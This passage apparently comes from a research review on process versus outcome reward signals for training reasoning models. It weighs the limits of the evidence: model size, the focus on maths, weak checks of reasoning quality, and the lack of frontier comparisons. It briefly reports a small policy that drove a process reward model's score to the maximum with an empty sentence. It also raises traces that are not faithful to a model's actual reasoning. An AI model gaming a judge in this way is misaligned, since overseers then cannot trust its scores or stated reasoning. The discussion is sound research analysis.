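Nearly all of the models are small by current standards, and it isn't clear which way this biases the results. The small models wrote short solutions, often under 1,000 tokens, and averaging over attempts more easily identifies which steps caused a mistake when solutions are short. Process signals may help more in traces of tens of thousands of tokens, as the Fine Cut result suggests. But a more capable policy may find a judge's weaknesses faster, and even a 1.5-billion-parameter policy in *Reward Under Attack* drove a PRM's score to the maximum with a single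 empty sentence.

Most of the comparisons in the table use maths because its answers are easy to check. Uesato and colleagues argue that training a model to get right answers in maths also favours right steps. If they are right, outcome-only training looks safer in these comparisons than it would elsewhere. The results are therefore least informative about tasks in which bad behaviour earns a good outcome, where a process signal might matter most.

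The measurements of reasoning quality are weak too. People checked the traces in only one row of the table, and they often disagreed. In the other rows, the judge is usually another language model, which may give higher scores to the style that training produced. Most of these checks also measure whether the written steps are correct, not whether they are faithful to the model's actual reasoning. Uesato and colleagues noted about their own results that most of the reasoning may happen inside the network and never appear in the trace.

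No developer has published a controlled comparison on a frontier model. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero are much larger than any pair of models in the table, but they differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the training signals. Moonshot reported that Kimi K2.5's trained swarm beat a single agent, but it didn't include a version trained on the outcome alone. The companies with the strongest models may have run such comparisons privately, since a difference of a few points matters most to them.
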